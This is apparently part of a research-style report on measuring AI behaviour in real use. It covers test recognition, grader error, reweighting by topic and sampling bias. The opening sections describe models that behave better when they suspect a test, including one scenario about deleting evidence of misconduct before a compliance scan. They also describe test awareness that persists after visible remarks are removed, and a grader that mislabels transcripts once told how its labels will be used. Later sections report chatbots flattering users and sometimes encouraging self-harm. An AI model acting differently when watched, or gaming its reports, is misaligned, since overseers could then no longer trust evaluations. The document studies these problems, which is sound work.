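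Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested with those on a similar prompt that didn't, which gave them a direction associated with testing. They also found directions associated with ideas such as fake or suspicious content. They then suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through scenarios that gave it an incentive to misbehave. In one scenario, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan.

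| Test | Runs that mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The top figure comes from the most effective directions, and most of the others produced 5% or less. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misaligned actions in the temptation scenarios, so the increase probably did not come just from disrupting the model. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions also contained information about ethical behaviour, or that suppressing them had damaged the model's reasoning. The company also points out that the effect needn't involve a plan to deceive, because recognising a test might simply prompt the model to follow its principles.

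Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody will really be hurt. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports effects in both directions from experiments that pushed models towards or away from awareness of a test. In scenarios presented as real, pushing Qwen3 away from awareness raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 20.1% to 41.8%. Pushing another model, QwQ, towards awareness raised its share from 36.2% to 56.3%.

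The evidence on whether models' written remarks about being tested affect their behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of optional label in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they removed every detected remark about testing from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7.0 percentage points remained in one model and 65.3 in another. Because these models were trained to behave this way, the result doesn't show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that the behaviour can continue after the remarks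 are removed. Developers who delete such remarks, or train a model not to make them, may therefore lose a warning sign without changing the behaviour.

### Which results it biases

A small formula shows how the three claims fit together. Suppose a model takes a share *a*₁ of test runs for tests and a share *a*₂ of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves with probability *p* when it suspects a test and *q* when it doesn't. If the contexts are otherwise alike,

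rate in tests − rate in real use = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) × (*p* − *q*)

If a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 5% of real conversations, never misbehaves when suspicious, and otherwise misbehaves 5% of the time, it will misbehave in 1% of tests and 4.75% of real conversations. If suspicion has no effect on behaviour (*p* = *q*), the two rates will be equal, however easily the model spots tests. The detector's figures of 98.9% to 100% therefore don't establish a bias by themselves.

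Clean results on alignment tests are the most at risk, because models often suspect they are being tested and the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that this suspicion can reduce misbehaviour. The rule of three limits the failure rate in real use only if the model behaves in the test as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If a model is less careful when it thinks a scenario is fictional, the test exaggerates the danger. Scores on capability tests can also be too low or too high, since a model might deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

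Comparisons between models are less reliable if newer models recognise tests more often. Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the temptation scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none, but Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 8–9% when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of the test. Most of the apparent improvement on that test could therefore be due to recognition. On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, while Sonnet 4.5's stayed at a few percent even with recognition suppressed, so most of that improvement looks real. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because Anthropic didn't report suppressing recognition in Sonnet 4.

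Comparing two conditions within one test is safer, provided both look equally like a test. Both versions of Lynch and colleagues' grading prompt mentioned training, so any suspicion was probably similar in each. But a condition that adds an implausible threat may change behaviour partly because it reveals the test.

Test recognition affects real traffic less because models rarely treat real conversations as possible tests. Replayed conversations share much of this advantage, and their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of production on all three of OpenAI's measures. If a model behaves better because it mistakes a real conversation for a test, the user still gets the better behaviour, so it belongs in the prevalence figure.

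Some real conversations come from people testing the model, and a study that counts them as ordinary use will be slightly inaccurate. It is a larger problem when researchers use average behaviour to predict what a model will do in rare, high-stakes situations, because those are the real situations that most resemble tests. A real office agent facing the situation in Anthropic's blackmail experiment might reasonably suspect a test. Researchers can learn little about what it would do next from the low rate of suspicion across millions of ordinary conversations.

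## Errors when language models label conversations

The low rate of suspicion in ordinary conversations, like almost every other rate from real traffic, comes from a language model grader, and usually nobody reads the conversations to check its labels. Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.076% for severe potential for reality distortion is the share of conversations to which Claude Opus 4.5 gave that rating. When a behaviour is rare, the grader's rate can be several times the true rate even if more than 99% of its labels are correct.

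### Missed cases and false alarms

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. The *false-positive rate* is one minus the specificity. Suppose an assistant confirms a delusion in 1,000 out of a million conversations, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
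|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion confirmed | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No delusion confirmed | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 0.19% of the conversations, nearly double the true prevalence of 0.1%. It labels 99.89% of the conversations correctly, but more than half of its flags are wrong because the conversations it could wrongly flag far outnumber the true cases.

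The flagged conversations are the true cases the grader caught plus the non-cases it flagged by mistake. As shares of all conversations,

measured rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0019.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The paper points out that when violations are rare, false positives matter far more than missed cases. A grader that misses half the true cases halves the measured rate, but false positives can multiply it many times over. With the error rates in the example, the two kinds of error would cancel out at a prevalence of about 1%, and above that the measured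 rate would be slightly too low.

Pinterest's experts typically found that the false positives were borderline content rather than harmless content. Similarly, a grader looking for conversations in which the assistant confirmed a delusion might flag some in which it was merely too agreeable. Such errors inflate the reported rate by counting cases of a different, milder problem.

### Two ways to correct the rate

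Solving the formula for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) gives back 0.001.

The correction can be imprecise because researchers have to estimate the grader's error rates from conversations that people have labelled. If people check 10,000 conversations without the behaviour and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from under 0.01% to 0.16%. Dobi and colleagues therefore mostly check content that doesn't break the rules. They normally report the uncorrected rate, and apply the correction only once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the uncorrected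 rate.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is unstable when a grader is only slightly better than chance, because its denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. If the measured rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence.

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the conversations, and the researcher uses the average difference between their labels and the grader's to adjust the grader's rate on the rest:

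estimate = grader's rate on the rest − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

For example, a grader might flag 6% of 100,000 conversations. In a separate sample of 1,000, it flags 6.2% and people flag 5%, so subtracting the difference of 1.2 percentage points from 6% gives an estimate of 4.8%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, and that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. A refined version gives the grader's labels less weight when they predict people's labels poorly.

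The method fails if the labelled conversations aren't a random sample of the same traffic, and it needs a very large number of them when the behaviour is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one true case and one false positive, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on chance. People would have to read more than 100,000 conversations to estimate the prevalence in the example to within 0.02 percentage points, according to Chen and colleagues' variance formula.

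Sampling suspicious material more heavily, as in stratified sampling, takes much less work. Dobi and colleagues did this using risk scores from Pinterest's safety systems, which made violations 6 to 11 times as common in their samples. Somebody still has to read the material, which is a bigger obstacle for private conversations than for Pinterest posts.

### What the 0.076% figure can support

Sharma and colleagues tested their grader, Opus, on 50 English conversations. One person rated each conversation on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for amplifying factors. Opus matched 74.3% of the person's 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96.3%. The conversations came from users who had sent feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that an early grader had rated severe.

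This test is much too small to support a rate of 0.076%, and the researchers don't report how often Opus wrongly chose "severe". Even if it never did so in the 50 conversations, by the rule of three its false-positive rate could be as high as 6%, about 80 times the published figure. Measuring agreement within one level also means that a severe rating for a moderate case would count as a success. Opus found moderate potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 245 conversations. If that rate is right, and Opus rated a further one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would add about 0.05 percentage points to the severe rate, well over half of 0.076%.

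The published rate sets a tighter limit. There can't be more false positives than flags, so the false-positive rate across all conversations can't be much above 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument about their separate graders for distortion that had actually happened, saying that an error-prone grader would have produced many false detections. But a false-positive rate of 0.076%, though low by most standards, could still mean that every conversation flagged as severe was a false positive.

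The screening stage makes the result more believable because it removed most conversations before Opus could mislabel them. Opus rated about 1,140 (roughly 1%) of the remaining 110,233 as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to 0.5% of the conversations it read, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes. For most of the severe ratings to be correct, Opus's specificity would have to exceed about 99.5% on conversations that had passed the screen, which are probably harder to judge than average. Its specificity may well be that high, but 50 conversations are too few to show it.

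The cases lost in screening matter less. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screen discarded 12% of those that the full graders rated moderate or severe for any distortion or amplifying factor. If it also discarded 12% of the conversations with severe reality distortion, correcting for this would raise the estimated rate only from 0.076% to 0.086%. But the researchers compared the screen with Opus, not with people, so the test doesn't count cases that both models would miss.

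With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error alone would put the rate between about 0.072% and 0.080%. That range doesn't account for any errors in Opus's ratings.

The descriptions of users who believed they were under surveillance, and of Claude replying "CONFIRMED", are some evidence that many flags were correct. However, Opus wrote the descriptions on which the summaries were based. Severe cases probably do happen, but rarely. The estimate of 76,000 a day could easily be too high by a factor of two.

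### OpenAI's mental health estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced changes that the company had made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI also estimated how often users showed signs of a crisis. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives these figures for a typical week:

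| Possible signs of | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |

Among 800 million weekly users, these shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures estimate how many people wrote something that suggested a crisis, not how many had a diagnosed condition.

Figures for users are even more sensitive to false positives than figures for messages, because each message a user sends is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. Suppose a user is counted if at least one of their messages is flagged, the average user sends 50 messages a week, and the grader wrongly flags one ordinary message in 100,000. About 0.05% of users would then have at least one false flag. That would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people with apparent signs of psychosis or mania, even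 though nine out of ten flags would be correct. The correct flags would mostly come from a small number of users who each sent many worrying messages.

OpenAI may use a stricter rule for counting users, such as requiring several flagged messages, which would greatly reduce this problem. But if one flag is enough, even a very low false-positive rate could produce most of the estimate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require testing about 300,000 ordinary messages and finding no false flags. For suicidal planning, the same error rate would account for about a third of the estimate.

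Missed cases would make the estimates too low. Someone planning suicide may never mention it to ChatGPT, and someone in a manic episode may ask only for help with an ambitious business plan. City AM's *ChatGPT* includes a warning that psychosis and mania are "challenging to detect". The number of users in crisis could therefore be higher than OpenAI's estimate even if many flags are wrong.

### How often graders get it wrong

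In a replication of SycEval, a sycophancy test, two grader models gave very different results for the same answers. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a model answer 400 questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged each answer with a rebuttal that included a made-up citation. A grader labelled the original answer and the reply to the rebuttal as correct or incorrect, and any change between the two counted as sycophancy. With GPT-4o as the grader, the test flagged 93 of the 400 cases. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, it flagged 40, including 29 of the cases flagged with GPT-4o.

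The researchers then read 20 of the 40 cases that Gemini had flagged and their own grader had cleared. In 11 of them, the model being tested had stuck to a correct answer, and Gemini had marked the reply wrong because of its wording or format. In the other nine, the model had corrected a genuine mistake, which SycEval counts as sycophancy by design. Better grading would remove the first 11 flags, but removing the other nine would require a better definition of sycophancy.

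Graders also miss problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied program-generated conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the automatic quality check caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none. The researchers estimated that the check caught about 18% of recurring problems overall.

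Most of this failure came from the design of the check and the scoring form rather than the model's judgement. The check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the grader's quality scores. The grader had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of the 114 notes about the basket or order confirmation, 113 were in conversations marked down for "brand voice", because the scoring form had no suitable category. A study of real conversations could miss failures in the same way if it used too few categories.

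If a check flags 10% of conversations, has a sensitivity of 20% and never raises a false alarm, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a true rate of 50%. The correction can't help with the batch in which the check caught nothing, because scaling up a measured rate of zero still gives zero.

Both corrections assume that people's labels are correct, but people make mistakes too. Two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee conversations, and one found 15 with defects while the other found nine. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. Pulipaka and colleagues measured agreement on sycophancy with a score that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between human raters was 0.60, while agreement between the study's grader and human labels was 0.75 on one set of conversations and 0.63 on another.

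Using a stronger model helps, but models differ in the mistakes they make. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a trained human reviewer, judging both against experts' labels. In one policy area, the share of violations caught was 14 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the reviewer. It was 4 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also raised more false alarms. A majority vote of three models came close to the reviewer's overall accuracy. A majority vote of three people was better than one person, so the human baseline could also be improved.

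### Errors that differ between groups

A grader's mistakes are especially misleading when they are more common in one group than another. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations in English and 0.10% in Hindi. With 500,000 harmless conversations in each language, it would produce about 250 false flags in English and 500 in Hindi. A statistical test would show a clear difference even if the assistant behaved identically in both languages. Collecting more data would make the false finding look more certain, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the grader's bias.

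Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. The models' labels more often hid a real difference than produced a false one.

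When the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction, they wrongly found a difference in 30% to 40% of cases where none existed. Using only 100 human labels reduced this to about 10%. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the expected level, but sometimes raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for classifying political ideology. The risk approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance, so a large difference between groups is safer to trust than a marginal one. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain. Current models probably make fewer mistakes than those tested in 2025, but a more accurate model can still be biased between groups.

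The Claude study has this problem with languages, because the researchers tested the grader only on English conversations. Errors may also differ by topic, but the grader would have to wrongly flag about 7% of relationship and lifestyle conversations to explain the whole gap between 8% for that topic and under 1% for software. The ranking of the two topics is therefore probably right, but the size of the gap is less certain.

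Accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the reply. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two graders mark exam answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and measured the graders' quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores 0.

| Subject | Grader | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
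|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Correcting one model's score with grader error rates estimated on another model can make the comparison less accurate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, this correction made the better model appear worse with high confidence. Observational studies that compare conversations before and after a new release run the same risk, because the new model may phrase its mistakes in ways the grader is less likely to notice.

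Companies often use one of their models to grade conversations with another from the same family, as Anthropic did when Opus rated conversations with Claude. Zhang and colleagues list self-preference among the biases documented in graders. Two models with similar training might also miss the same problems, so that the grader accepts flattery an outsider would notice. This would lower the grader's sensitivity and make the company's product look better than it is.

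Fiedler's results show how hard such a bias is to identify. Gemma 4 was much worse at marking biology answers from Gemma 3, a model in its own family, than those from Qwen. But so was Mistral Large, so Gemma 3's answers may just have been harder to mark. The obvious check is to have graders from several companies label the same conversations. This is easy with public chats, but private ones would have to be sent to a competitor.

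A grader may also have a stake in the outcome, or behave as if it did. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, telling Claude Opus 4.8 how developers would use its labels made it mislabel most of the transcripts. A test of a grader's accuracy therefore needs to use the same prompt as the study.

### Why common behaviour is easier to measure

Laboratory studies also use graders, but often for behaviour that is common in the test. The table shows what a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would report.

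| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 52% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 40% | 36.6% | 2% |

The same grader would overstate a true rate of 0.1% elevenfold but measure a true rate of 10% almost exactly. Experimenters often choose difficult prompts so that failures will be common, as OpenAI did for its tests on mental health. False positives distort the resulting error rates less, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the rates from its tests are "not representative of average production traffic".

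Experiments also benefit from comparing two conditions. If a grader's error rates are the same in both,

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The false positives cancel, and the grader only makes the effect look smaller. With the grader in the table, a true increase from 10% to 40% would look like an increase from 9.9% to 36.6%, or 26.7 percentage points instead of 30. The false positives don't cancel if the experimental change also alters the grader's error rates, for example by making the transcripts more emotional.

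Even when a behaviour is common, a bad grader can make its measured rate unreliable. In the SycEval replication, the rate was 23% with one grader and 10% with the other because they disagreed about many answers. The researchers could read the disputed transcripts and find the mistakes, which is an advantage of laboratory work. Some experiments hardly need a grader. PropensityBench, for example, could record whether a model used the forbidden tool.

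Grader error becomes a bigger problem for laboratory tests as models improve. If a model's true failure rate fell from 10% to 0.5%, the rate measured by the grader in the table would fall from 9.9% to 1.4%, so a twentyfold improvement would look like a sevenfold one. More than two-thirds of the flags at the lower rate would be false, but a tester with a few thousand transcripts could read all the flagged ones.

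## How the mix of users distorts comparisons

A model's overall rate of a behavior depends on how the model acts in each context and how often each context comes up. If people use two models for different things, that difference can create a gap between the models' overall rates, hide one or reverse it, even if every conversation is graded perfectly.

### How a better model can look worse

Suppose two companies publish how often their models are sycophantic, meaning the models agree with or praise users more than the facts warrant. Suppose also that every conversation is about either coding or relationships.

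| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in coding chats | 2% | 1.5% |
| Sycophancy in relationship chats | 10% | 8% |
| Relationship chats as a share of traffic | 10% | 50% |
| Overall sycophancy | 2.8% | 4.75% |

Model B is less sycophantic on both topics. Its overall rate is higher because half of its conversations are about relationships, where both models are more sycophantic. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

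The usual remedy is *reweighting*. The researcher keeps B's rate for each topic but combines the rates in A's proportions:

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.15%

B is now ahead by 0.65 percentage points. Its traffic had added 2.6 points to its overall rate, which more than cancelled its better behaviour. Epidemiologists use the same method to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

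The researcher could also give A the same mix as B, which raises A's rate to 6%, 1.25 points above B's. B has the lower rate with any mix because it is less sycophantic on both topics, but the size of the gap depends on the mix. If B were instead sycophantic in 2.5% of coding chats, A would have the lower rate with A's mix (2.8% against 3.05%), but B would have the lower rate with B's mix (5.25% against 6%). The researcher would then have to report each topic separately or say which users the comparison is meant to represent.

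Differences in the mix of topics can also hide a gap between models. A model that was sycophantic in 2.4% of coding chats and 12.4% of relationship chats would be worse than A on both topics. But if only 4% of its chats were about relationships, its overall rate would be 2.8%, the same as A's.

### What reweighting cannot fix

Reweighting by topic assumes that conversations on the same topic are alike. But relationship chats may include both serious disputes and routine requests, such as help with a birthday message.

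| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in disputes | 12% | 16% |
| Sycophancy in routine requests | 2% | 6% |
| Disputes as a share of relationship chats | 80% | 20% |
| Sycophancy in all relationship chats | 10% | 8% |

The last row matches the first example, but B is now worse at both kinds of relationship chat. Reweighting by topic would hide this. The researcher could split the topic further, but some important differences, such as how much a user trusts the assistant, may not show in a transcript.

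Some features are also unsuitable for reweighting because the model influences them. If flattery keeps people talking, a flattering model will have longer conversations, and a researcher who compares only conversations of equal length will remove part of the effect. The model may also influence topics, since people might bring their relationship problems to B because it is warmer. In that case, 4.75% is the right figure for the rate of sycophancy on B's service, and 2.15% estimates the rate if A's users switched to B and kept asking about the same things.

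Reweighting is also less reliable when a group is small. Suppose a sample of 10,000 conversations includes only 100 about relationships, and the researcher reweights it to represent a service where such conversations are half the traffic. Those 100 conversations then determine half of the result. By the standard formula for the effect of unequal weights, the sample provides about as much information as 400 conversations drawn in the right proportions. If a group is missing from the sample, reweighting can't correct for its absence.

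### Whom each source leaves out

Companies' own logs are the largest source, but they omit many users. Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT used messages from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Sherwood News, these came from logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that the study covered the Free, Plus and Pro consumer plans, so it left out business accounts. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats from their OpenAI data.

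People probably opt out or use temporary chats more often when discussing things they want to keep private, such as an affair, an illness or a client's legal case. Logs may therefore underrepresent some of the conversations in which bad advice would do the most damage. The main danger for comparisons between models is that the share of missing conversations differs. If far more of one company's users opt out, its remaining conversations may look safer for that reason alone.

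WildChat's users are volunteers who had to agree twice to the release of their conversations, as Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh explain in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, with no account required and without the usual limits on use. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have attracted technically minded people, people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content.

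In *Adopt is not Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who had used the service on ten days or fewer, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing accounted for 21.6% and 3.5%. Overall, WildChat's users were most like Copilot's heaviest users.

Automated use makes the full WildChat collection even less typical. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of its conversations began with 500 characters that appeared in at least 100 conversations. One template, which sets up a playful chatbot for a group chat, appears over 200,000 times. Most of the most common templates date from after August 2024, so studies of the first release, which ends in May 2024, should be less affected.

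Conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like those that Sharma and colleagues analysed, come from users who cared enough to rate them. If users rate 2% of sycophantic conversations and 1% of others, a sycophancy rate of 3% across all conversations becomes about 5.8% among the rated ones. A comparison between models can still be valid, because a model with half the true rate would also have about half the rate among rated conversations. It becomes misleading if the two models' users rate differently, for instance if one group gives flattery a thumbs-up and the other leaves it unrated.

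Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States chose to share with researchers. The published figures come from 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations between July 2025 and June 2026. The researchers know more about these people than company logs usually record, so they could compare parents, and they found that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. Chatterji and colleagues, by contrast, had to guess users' gender from their first names.

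The panel's figures leave out children, people in other countries and anyone unwilling to share a year of their chats with a university. Reweighting could match the panel to the adult population by age and sex, but it couldn't correct for willingness to share. The panel also covers only ChatGPT, so researchers can't use it to compare ChatGPT with Claude.

### Counting conversations and counting people

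Gupta and colleagues used a language model to search 573,453 English conversations from WildChat for requests for fiction, and it found them in 34%. But 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of those conversations, and some requested versions of the same story for months. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. Labeling errors can't explain such a large drop, because in a check of 300 conversations, 97% of the model's fiction labels were correct and it found 94% of the true cases.

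Both figures are useful. Someone who wants to know how much of the chatbot's output is fiction needs the 34%, while the 7.1% is closer to what an average user does. In general, if user *i* has *n*ᵢ conversations and a behaviour occurs in a share *p*ᵢ of them,

rate per conversation = Σ *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

average rate per user = Σ *p*ᵢ / *N*

where *N* is the number of users. The two rates are equal only if *n*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are uncorrelated. In WildChat, the heaviest users asked for fiction much more than others did.

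A third measure is the share of people who have at least one such conversation, and it can be far higher than either of the others. In the Rutgers panel, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, but 47% of people had at least one. Adults in the panel averaged about 52 conversations. If each conversation had an independent 7.8% chance of being political, more than 98% of people with 52 conversations would have had one. The real share is lower, probably because some people discuss politics repeatedly and many have far fewer than 52 conversations. For the same reason, treating each conversation as an independent risk can overestimate how many users a rare failure affects.

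A few heavy users can also determine the result of a comparison between models. Suppose Model A is sycophantic in 2,800 of 100,000 conversations, and then one user has 1,000 more in which the model lavishly praises the same story. Model A's sycophancy rate rises from 2.8% to about 3.8%. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow, because it is calculated as if those 1,000 conversations were independent. Researchers can limit the number of conversations per user, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole users instead of single conversations.

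Both solutions require knowing which conversations came from the same person. WildChat records only a scrambled version of each IP address, so one person may appear under several addresses and several people may share one. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same area that had sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the median address in their collection had sent two story prompts, while the average was about 19. They also found near-identical prompts from different addresses, which could come from one person on several networks or from several people who had copied a prompt from the same forum.

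### A sample chosen by its outcome

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users selected because they reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the users came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. A companion study by Mehta and colleagues examines whether users or chatbots drive delusions.

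Choosing people in this way makes rare cases much easier to study. If OpenAI is right that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample would need about 27,000 users to include 19 of them. Moore, who had previously tested chatbots on simulated users in crisis, describes real users' data as "the natural next step" in Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026).

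The logs provide good evidence of how chatbots can respond to people in crisis. Two researchers read every message that the grader flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. A developer can see that this is unacceptable without a comparison group.

The study can't show how common such spirals are, since everyone in it had experienced one. It also can't show that flattery causes them, although the grader found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Suppose 100 in every million users develop delusions, and a chatbot flatters all 100. If it flatters everyone else too, knowing that a user was flattered doesn't help predict whether they are at risk. If it flatters only one in a thousand of the others, about one in eleven flattered users will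 have delusions. The 19 logs would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need logs from similar users who came to no harm. Even if flattery were more common among users with delusions, the delusions might have prompted it.

The logs can't be used to rank models either. Of the chats whose model the researchers could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o, but these people may simply have used GPT-4o more than other models. A fair comparison would need the number of people who used each model and how much they used it.

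Even within the sample, one participant supplied 31% of the messages and the top two supplied 48%, while the five smallest logs together made up less than 1%. Moore and colleagues therefore averaged across participants when they compared broad categories of behaviour. The labels are also rough. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, people agreed with only 19 of the 49 labels the grader had applied.

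### When the users change and their habits don't

The mix of users can also change within a single product. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of these users were probably new. For comparison, they sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day.

Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of the daily samples to 49.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users hardly changed, so these shifts are weak evidence that people were learning to use Copilot for harder tasks. Each user's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and users completed at most 2% more of their tasks. The corresponding changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later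 behaved differently from the start.

Conversations got longer across Copilot as a whole but shorter among moderately active users. This can happen when newcomers have longer conversations than existing users. Suppose 100 early users average two messages per conversation and later drop to 1.9, while 100 newcomers average four. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the overall average rises from 2 to 2.95, even though the early users' conversations got shorter.

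Hicke and Tomlinson note that their averages could hide people who changed in different directions. Their data is from 2024 and covers people using Copilot in English. Campaign Asia reports that the share of ChatGPT's active users with feminine first names rose from 37% in 2024 to 52%. These users mostly wanted writing and practical guidance, while those with masculine names more often wanted technical help. If sycophancy is more common in personal conversations than in technical ones, such a shift could raise the overall rate even if the model stayed the same, making it harder to compare rates before and after a model release.

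Following the same people over time largely avoids this problem. It introduces a smaller one, because people who dislike a new model may leave, and those who stay will make it look better than it is.

### Life advice on ChatGPT and Claude

On 29 November 2026, the New York Times reported, citing an internal OpenAI document, that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, compares this with Anthropic's finding that about 6% of Claude chats sought personal guidance, but describes the 6% as a share of users rather than conversations. The share of people can be six times the share of conversations, as in the Rutgers figures on politics.

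Part of the gap probably comes from who uses each product. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help had fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. Software made up roughly 40% of the Claude use that Sharma and colleagues studied. If nobody seeks personal guidance in a software chat, guidance accounts for 10% of Claude's other conversations. If coding were then as small a share of Claude's conversations as it is of ChatGPT's, guidance would rise from 6% to about 9.5% of the total. By this rough calculation, which combines data from different dates, coding explains about 40% of the gap.

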